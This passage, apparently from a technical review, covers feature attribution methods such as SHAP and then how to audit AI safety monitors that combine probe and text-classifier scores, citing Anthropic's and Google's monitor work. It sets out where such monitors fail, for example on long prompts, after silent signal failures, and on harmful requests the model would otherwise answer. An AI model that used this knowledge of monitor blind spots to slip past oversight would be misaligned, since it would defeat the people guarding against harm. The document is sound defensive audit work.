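C is independent of the others, and its figure is the same in all four checks. A's figure varies about nineteenfold, and A ranks above C in two checks and below it in the other two. An attribution can therefore pass one check and fail another even when both checks are correct.

### Shares compared with interventions in a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one stands for a recognisable concept. This autoencoder had 32,768 features for GPT-2's layer 7.

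The experiment had four steps:

1. Run sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 and record the features at the last token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Train two probes to predict from the features whether a review is positive. A logistic regression was right 76.1% of the time, and a small neural network using 116 of the features was right 73.5% of the time.
3. Attribute each probe's output to the features with SHAP and two methods based on gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the case, and Gradient × Input uses only the slope at the case.
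4. Change one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure the effect on the gap between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and the effects of steering across all 116 features. The "size" column ignores signs, and the "direction" column keeps them. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correction for multiple testing.

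| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Logistic regression | Probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of probe's weights | −0.011 | none |

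Four of these eleven results survived. The researchers count six of fifteen because they list SHAP and the two gradient methods separately for the logistic regression, where all three are algebraically identical. When they instead used ten random samples of 20 features each, none of the 150 results survived, although samples that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

For the neural network, the three attribution methods had correlations with one another between 0.42 and 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of faithfulness. They are right, since the methods use the same probe and background data and can therefore produce the same errors.

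The low correlations are not all evidence against SHAP, because the attributions explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2's own predictions. The researchers chose this comparison to learn whether a feature matters to the language model. But a feature's share can describe the probe exactly and still not match the measured effect if GPT-2 uses the feature differently than the probe does.

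The directional result for SHAP also has a simpler cause. With logistic regression, a feature's average share is its weight times the difference between its average over 2,000 test sentences and its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same data, so the expected difference is zero and its sign is due to chance. The average share therefore could not have predicted the direction of an effect.

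Shares computed for single sentences are a fairer test. Among the features active in a sentence, these shares correlated with the direction of ablation effects at 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged shares. The single-sentence shares were still close to useless for predicting direction. For the neural network, the averaged shares correlated better with the size of the effects, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

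Xie and Al-Moubayed also built 100 pairs of sentences in which they knew what changed the sentiment, because they had either deleted a sentence's only emotional word or added a short clause containing one. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well after additions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, but only about as well as chance after deletions (0.52).

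One suggested reason is that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features. Another possible reason is that most features are zero in most sentences, so a feature that a deletion has switched off looks normal against the background and gets a share near zero.

### A contribution that changes with the network

A share that is faithful to one classifier may not carry over to another trained on the same data. In *Decomposing images in a PRISM*, Campos, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) turned each image into many views, including pixel statistics, graphs of neighbouring regions, frequency patterns, a written description, and the pixels read in order along a winding path called a Hilbert curve. Another view, the similarity graph, linked each image to similar ones in the data set.

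Campos and colleagues tested the views on paintings in 125 styles, adding them one at a time to three classifiers: a linear one, a neural network that fed all the views into shared layers, and a network that gave each view its own encoder before the shared layers. The last three views added nothing measurable to any of the classifiers. The similarity graph and the Hilbert view lowered accuracy in the shared network, but with separate encoders their effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Campos and colleagues suggest that dissimilar views interfere with one another when they share layers.

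A share based on added accuracy would be negative for the Hilbert view in one network and about zero in the other, although the images and labels are identical. The evidence comes from one data set and one order of adding the views, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Separate encoders kept the two views from lowering accuracy but did not make them improve it. The results for each view alone were steadier, and the views ranked in nearly the same order across five kinds of classifier.

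A classifier's effect on a combination also depends on the other components. When Campos and colleagues averaged the predictions of a large pretrained network with those of a classifier built on their views, accuracy sometimes fell. When the combination also included an older image descriptor called Fisher Vector, the effect was consistently neutral or positive.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

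Experiments cover only the models that researchers try. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a feature's share can guarantee about any model. They considered a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved slightly from its current value, such as a loan applicant wondering whether a higher income would help.

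The theorems cover attribution methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, the efficiency axiom for one prediction, means that the shares add up to the output minus its average over background data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack linearity when features are correlated, because one feature's share then depends partly on another's weight.

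The result also assumes that the background data include values of the feature outside the small range the user cares about. A further assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

The proof changes the model away from the input being explained. Suppose the model has one feature, whose present value is 0.1, and its output there is also 0.1. By completeness, the feature's share is 0.1 minus the model's average output. Raising or lowering the output elsewhere, while leaving it unchanged near 0.1, can give the average, and therefore the share, any value. If the average is −0.9, the share is 1, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near 0.1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many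 features.

Any share can therefore occur with any local behaviour. If a test uses only the share, its worst-case chances of a correct "yes" and a correct "no" add up to at most 1, the total for a coin flip.

This result concerns the worst model in the class, and trained networks might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether a feature's share could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to that feature, and which way to move the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

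The first of those tests treats a large positive share as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. That inference would fail about half the time even in a linear model. There, the share is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a below-average value reverses the sign. A user who divided the share by that distance would recover the weight exactly. Practitioners do read raw shares without this correction, so the experiment tests a real habit, but it understates what a careful user could learn.

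The theorem allows for such corrections and still holds for rich models. It does not apply to late fusion by a weighted sum of scores. In the score A + C, for example, if A's reading is 2 and its share is 2, its weight must be 1. The theorem matters when a neural network can combine the views in arbitrary ways.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

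$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n,$$

with no false alarms. For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give 92%. Moving ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing a view's single score is therefore cheap, while testing its raw features may not be.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail, which supports treating a whole view as one player.

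### Irrelevant features with large shares

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define feature importance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They find classifiers in which irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

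Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 or 7 (depending on feature 2) when feature 3 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The case to explain has the values 1, 1 and 2, so its output is 1, which feature 1 alone guarantees. The payoff of a coalition of features is the average output over all inputs that match the case on those features.

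| Coalition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 1.417 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.667 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| All | 1 |

The Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Feature 1 lowers the payoff when it joins first or after feature 2 and raises it when it joins after feature 3. These effects cancel. The features are independent, so correlation does not affect the result, and interventional and conditional removal give the same payoffs.

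*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk Marques-Silva gave in July 2026, reports how common the problem is among all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens for about 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature has the largest share for only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions also exist for larger numbers of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples to models whose output has no jumps.

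These results show that a Shapley value based on average output is a bad guide to which features guarantee a prediction. It may still be a good measure of how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Someone who learns only that feature 3 equals 2 should lower their estimate of the output from 1.417 to 0.5, and the share of −0.5 reflects that. Marques-Silva also attributes the problem to the payoff, not to Shapley's theory.

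### Corrected payoffs

The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but changes the payoff. *The Explanation Game* (2025) gives a coalition a payoff of 1 if its features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, every coalition that contains feature 1 gets 1, so feature 1 has a share of 1 and the others have 0. Irrelevant features always get zero under this rule. An earlier compromise set the payoff to the probability that the prediction stays the same, which gives feature 1 a share of ½ and the others 0. According to Marques-Silva, that version fixes the problem for other models but not for yes-or-no classifiers.

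However, an all-or-nothing payoff doesn't reflect how much each view affects the output. For a fused score of 2A + 0.01C, a coalition guarantees the exact output only if it contains both views, so each gets ½. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance for small changes in the output, which can reduce C's share to zero, but then the shares depend on the tolerance.

Checking sufficiency over every possible input is also impractical for large models. The tool nuSHAP checks it only against a sample, such as the training data. If no two cases in the sample have the same reading on any view, every view looks sufficient on its own and all get equal shares. Conditional removal has the same exact-match problem.

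Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a score that is 1 when the top five features match in order and 0 when the two lists have none in common. The average score ranged from 0.84 on a small iris data set to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. He takes this as evidence that SHAP's results are very poor. But the two tools compute different payoffs, so a low score shows that the choice of payoff matters a great deal, not which ranking is more useful.

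## Auditing AI monitors that combine several signals

The choice of payoff has practical consequences when the classifier is a monitor and its views are signals about an AI model. An operator may want to know why the monitor flagged a conversation, whether a signal is worth running, or whether anyone would notice if a signal stopped working. Each question calls for a different payoff, and a signal can matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for another.

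### A probe and a text classifier in one score

In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, the monitor from the first section, about 5.5% of traffic passes the probe's gate and also gets a score from a text classifier. The final score for that traffic is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where both scores are log-odds that the exchange is harmful. The gate saves money, because the probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The whole monitor used 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous one.

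They chose this pairing after comparing several. The candidates were a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and another about a third of that size. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information out of a model. They set the threshold for each candidate and each pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and counted the successful attacks. The probe and the larger text classifier together let the fewest through. Pairing the two text classifiers took more compute and helped only modestly.

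The researchers' explanation is that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other. The probe was trained on labels from yet another text classifier, so its different mistakes probably come from its input or its simple linear form rather than from its training labels. But these correlations cover only attacks. At a fixed refusal rate, it matters just as much whether the signals raise false alarms on the same harmless requests, and on this the paper reports only that the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

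Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each pair by minimising the number of successful attacks on the test set, which makes the reported results slightly too good. The bias is probably small, since they fitted one number to thousands of exchanges, and equal weights did nearly as well for the winning pair. They do not explain how they chose the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for the monitor on Sonnet 4.5.

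This flat optimum is unsurprising. If two signals separate attacks from harmless traffic equally well and have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, moving the weights from 50–50 to 70–30 shrinks the separation (the gap between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation) by less than 3%. The exact weights are therefore weak evidence of which signal matters more.

Google's cascade for Gemini does not produce a fused score that could be divided among its signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the cascade made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, with the language model handling under 10% of cases. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The paper's error measure, which is a choice of payoff, gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a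 false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. A signal that rarely raises false alarms on ordinary traffic would earn less credit if the measure weighted these errors equally.

### Why 0.55 and 0.45 are not shares of credit

Anthropic's probe has a 55% weight in the monitor's score, but its share of the credit for a decision depends on which scores count as "nothing unusual". For example, if the probe scores 3 and the text classifier scores 1 in a hypothetical exchange, the final score is 2.1, and the credit can be divided only after choosing a baseline score for each.

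| Baseline for probe and classifier | Probe's contribution | Classifier's contribution | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 79% and 21% |
| −4 and −6 | 3.85 | 3.15 | 55% and 45% |
| −4 and −2 | 3.85 | 1.35 | 74% and 26% |

A log-odds score of zero means a 50% chance of harm, which is unrealistic for ordinary traffic, so the second row uses the typical scores of benign exchanges, −4 and −6, as baselines. Because the final score is a weighted sum, these contributions equal the interventional Shapley values with benign traffic as the background. Each signal's share of the total matches its weight only because both scores happen to be 7 above their baselines. If the classifier's typical benign score were −2, the probe's share would be 74%.

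The gate complicates the division of credit further. Suppose it opens when the probe scores above 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the final score is above 0. In another exchange the probe scores 1 and the classifier scores 8, so the final score is 4.15. Without a gate, replacing the probe's score with −4 would still leave 1.4 and an alarm, while replacing the classifier's score with −6 would leave −2.15 and no alarm, so the classifier would get all the credit. With the gate, an exchange with a probe score of −4 never reaches the classifier and raises no alarm. The alarm therefore needs both signals, and each gets half the credit, although the weights and scores are the same as before.

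The classifier does not score the other 94.5% of traffic. An auditor therefore cannot get the typical benign score of −6 from the logs, which contain classifier scores only for exchanges that the probe flagged. The average of those scores is probably higher, and using it instead would shift credit toward the probe, as in the third row.

The selection also distorts correlations. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7 over all traffic, their correlation within the 5.5% with the highest probe scores is only about 0.35, so the signals would look much more complementary in the logs than they are. An operator can fix both problems by sending a random sample of the remaining traffic to the classifier, only to record its scores. Sampling one exchange in a thousand would add less than 2% to the classifier's workload.

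### What a probe adds to cheaper signals

A probe can look informative because it repeats something that the operator could measure without it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes that predict where a language model will guess the next token wrong. Much of that information is already in the model's output confidence, the probability that it gives to its top choice. To measure what the probe adds, Carmichael took the probe's score and the model's error, removed the part of each that confidence and the size of the activation vector could predict, and correlated what was left.

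In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the rank correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, a loss of 44%. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed 60.3% of the raw signal on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. The target was prediction error, so the 60.3% figure does not apply to probes for harm. But an auditor can apply the same subtraction to any probe, using whatever signals the operator already has that take less compute.

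Carmichael also divided the overlap among four controls: confidence, entropy (the spread of the model's predictions over possible tokens), how typical the activation vector was, and how common the token was. Together they explained a stable total of about 67% of the signal, but their individual shares depended on the order in which they were entered, because the controls are correlated. Across the 24 possible orders, confidence's share ranged from −2% to 26% and entropy's from 5% to 36%.

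A single Shapley value for each control would hide this range. Confidence and entropy both describe the model's output distribution, so pooling them and reporting one figure for the pair would be more informative.

Noise can also easily look like a complementary signal. Carmichael flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens by confidence and 10% by the probe. Of all the errors, 10.8% were caught by the probe but missed by confidence. A random score that flags 10% of tokens would catch 8.1% of the errors in the same way. At a 20% flag rate, the figures were 14.9% for the probe and 13.0% for a random score. Counting the errors that only one signal catches will therefore overstate its value unless the auditor subtracts what a random signal with the same flag rate would catch.

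### The model's own refusal

The monitored model's own refusals are also a signal, since it refuses many harmful requests without any monitor. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether monitors built on activations detect more than these refusals do. They ran 38 such monitors on 15 open models, using 2,248 requests that included harmful ones worded to look harmless and harmless ones worded to look harmful.

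Any monitor catches more by flagging more, so comparing the monitors at their own thresholds would have been unfair. Instead, for each model, the monitor's threshold was set to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The models' refusals typically caught 32% of the harmful requests.

One of the monitors, Latent Guard, scores a request by whether its activations look more like those of known harmful requests or of known harmless ones. The result depended on where in the input the researchers took the activations:

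| Signal | Harmful requests caught | Models where it beat refusal | Models where refusal beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32% | | |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's instruction | 23% | 0 | 13 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% | 12 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues found that the second version, which looks like a clear improvement, mostly follows the model's decision to refuse. They compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. A score that reflects only the request cannot track both models' decisions on these requests, so their statistic for it is zero. The statistic was 0.05 for the activations at the end of the instruction and 0.42 for those just before the reply, compared with 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal.

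The pattern held across all 38 monitors. Those with a statistic of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 percentage points over refusal, while those at 0.25 or more gained between 4 and 10. No monitor had a statistic between 0.18 and 0.25.

Part of the gain came from the labels. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of phrases, so they missed refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the second version's extra catches were therefore requests the model had already handled safely, though it also flagged some that the model answered in full.

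An audit that ignores refusals would overrate a signal that reflects the model's decision to refuse, such as a probe just before the reply. Removing the probe would lower detection on a set of harmful requests, so the probe would get a large share of the credit, even though the extra detections would often be requests the model was going to refuse anyway. The auditor can prevent this by treating the refusal as present in every coalition, or by counting only harmful requests that the model would answer. Cunningham and colleagues took the second approach and filtered refusals out of their attack data.

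Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much this choice of payoff matters. The study tested four text classifiers, two probes and a version of Latent Guard, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Their catch rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for harmful requests the model refused as for those it answered. Most still had an area under the ROC curve above 0.85 for separating harmful from harmless requests, so the usual summary statistic did not reveal the problem.

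Karne then tested whether pairs of monitors did better on 344 harmful requests that the model answered in some wordings and refused in others.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, alarm if either flags | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor, lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, average of the scores | 1% | 133 |
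| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

The pair in the second row seems to prevent 45 misses, but lowering the single monitor's threshold until it has the same false-alarm rate prevents 37 of them. Karne held each of the 21 pairs to a 1% false-alarm rate. Raising an alarm when either monitor flagged a request never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores beat it for only one pair. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would have. Using all seven monitors was worse than using the best one alone, because the weaker monitors used up some of the allowed false alarms.

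These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where the second signal helped substantially at a fixed refusal rate, but the two studies combined different things. Anthropic's probe and text classifier were trained on the same narrow subject, used both the request and the model's reply, and were about equally strong. Karne's monitors were general-purpose, used only the request, and varied widely in quality. So whether a second signal is worth having has to be determined separately for each monitor, at the false-alarm rate its operator can accept.

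### Three questions and the payoff for each

A small example distinguishes the three questions an operator might ask. Suppose a monitor averages the scores of a probe and two text classifiers. For both harmless cases and attacks, each signal's scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, but the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 2 for attacks. Within each group, the text classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the probe's scores are independent of both. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless cases, the monitor detects 66% of attacks.

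An engineer can remove a signal on purpose, average the others, and set a new threshold that again flags 1% of harmless cases. A signal can also fail without warning and always output 0 while the threshold stays the same.

| Signal affected | Detection after removal, new threshold | Detection after failure, old threshold | False alarms after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | 1% |
| One text classifier | 69% | 22% | 0.02% |
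| Both text classifiers | 37% | 0.1% | almost none |
| Probe | 39% | 29% | 0.4% |

**Which signal can the operator drop?** The relevant measure is detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, shown in the first column of results. With a plain average of the three signals, removing one text classifier raises detection by 3 points, because the two text classifiers rely on largely the same evidence but together get two thirds of the weight. With the best weights for all three signals, detection is 71%, and removing one text classifier lowers it by 1 to 2 points. The saving from running one fewer classifier may well justify that loss.

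Shapley values do not answer this question. With the same payoff, each text classifier's share is 17 points and the probe's is 32. An operator who took 17 points to be the loss from dropping one classifier would keep running a classifier that adds almost nothing to the other signals. Removing both classifiers, however, would lower the payoff by 29 points.

If a signal fails without anyone noticing, nobody resets the threshold. The text classifier was safe to remove on purpose, but its unnoticed failure does more damage than that of any other single signal, cutting detection from 66% to 22%. The fused score still includes the failed classifier's output, and a constant 0 there pulls every attack's score down toward the benign average. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could defeat a monitor as effectively as an attack, and they recommend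 testing the whole system end to end.

In this example the false alarms nearly vanish too, so an operator who tracks the number of flags would soon notice. Smaller failures are harder to spot. Suppose a service handles 100,000 queries a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial. That makes 50 flags a day, with chance variation of about 7, so a failure that removed a tenth of the flags would be too small to notice on any one day. Over 30 days the shortfall would be 150 flags, which would stand out against a chance variation of about 39.

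The raw scores give a faster warning. When one of two text classifiers gets stuck, the 0.9 correlation between their scores disappears immediately, whether or not the number of flags changes.

**Why did the monitor flag this case?** The payoff is the final score, or the alarm itself, for one exchange. For a weighted sum, the contributions relative to typical benign scores are a reasonable answer. The auditor can check them by rerunning the decision with one signal set to its benign value. In the exchange with scores of 3 and 1, replacing the classifier's score with −6 lowers the final score to −1.05, and replacing the probe's score with −4 keeps the gate shut. Under the illustrative thresholds of 0, neither signal would have raised the alarm without the other, which a reviewer may find more useful than contributions of "55% and 45%". Neither the contributions nor the reruns show which part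 of the conversation raised the scores. To find that part, the auditor has to change the text and run the monitor again.

### A procedure for the audit

The steps below combine these points with the requirements that Gao sets out for turning a probe's score into an alarm.

1. **Fix the terms in advance.** Write down what counts as harm, what counts as one case, which cheaper signals the monitor has to beat, and the false-alarm rate that the operator can afford.
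2. **Log the raw scores.** Record each signal before weighting, at the moment when the final score peaked, together with the gate's decision and the versions of the model and the classifiers. Score a random sample of the traffic that the gate did not escalate.
3. **State the payoff and the baseline.** Report them next to every share. For detection, count only harmful requests that the model would answer.
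4. **Pool correlated signals.** Measure the correlations separately among harmless and harmful cases, and treat strongly correlated signals as one group.
5. **Remove each signal and each group.** Refit the weights on separate data, reset the threshold to the same false-alarm rate, and record the change in detection.
6. **Simulate failures.** Repeat the removals with the old weights and threshold, and check whether the numbers that the operator watches would have moved.
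7. **Repeat on new traffic** and after every change to the monitored model.

Steps 5 and 6 use the same cases and the same removals, so running both adds little work.

Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low takes many harmless cases. If an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Gao calculates that the engineer therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 2,995 cases for a rate of 0.1%, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their comparisons. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

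Those cases also have to be independent, and each must be the unit on which a false alarm burdens the operator, such as a whole task. If a monitor scores an agent ten times during one task, and each score has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm. An audit that counted scores instead of tasks would report a false alarm rate of 5%.

The choice of harmless cases can reverse a result. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on 4,000 labelled examples and compared it with refusal. When they set the false-alarm rate on all their harmless requests, the probe's detection rate for harmful requests was 2 points lower than refusal's. It was 47 points higher when they used only harmless requests containing alarming words, and 8 points lower when they used only harmless requests written to look like attempts to trick the model. The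 leave-one-out effect of a signal can change in the same way, so the harmless cases should resemble the traffic the monitor will face, including the difficult cases.

Even a carefully set threshold may not hold on new data. In a test on an agent that used tools, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rates on fresh cases were between 18.7% and 20.0%. One probe in that test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, yet at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. The sample is small, and Gao labels the test as having too little support for a firm conclusion, but it still shows why the audit needs to measure detection at the working threshold rather than an average over all thresholds.

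*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google paper, reports a similar change with longer inputs. One probe design, trained only on short prompts, missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in very long ones. Redesigned probes, also trained without long examples, missed as few as 2% to 5% of attacks in very long prompts. The original probe would have looked strong in an audit on short prompts, and an operator who dropped the language model on that evidence would have lost most of the protection for long prompts.

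The monitored model changes too, and a probe depends on its internal states. Carmichael found that the part of the probe's signal that confidence could not explain varied sharply between related models, from 0.286 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 0.091 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Across published training checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it fell from 0.314 early on to 0.106 at the end, while the model's predictions kept improving. An operator who upgrades the monitored model could therefore lose most of what a probe contributed, even if the traffic and fusion weights stay the same.
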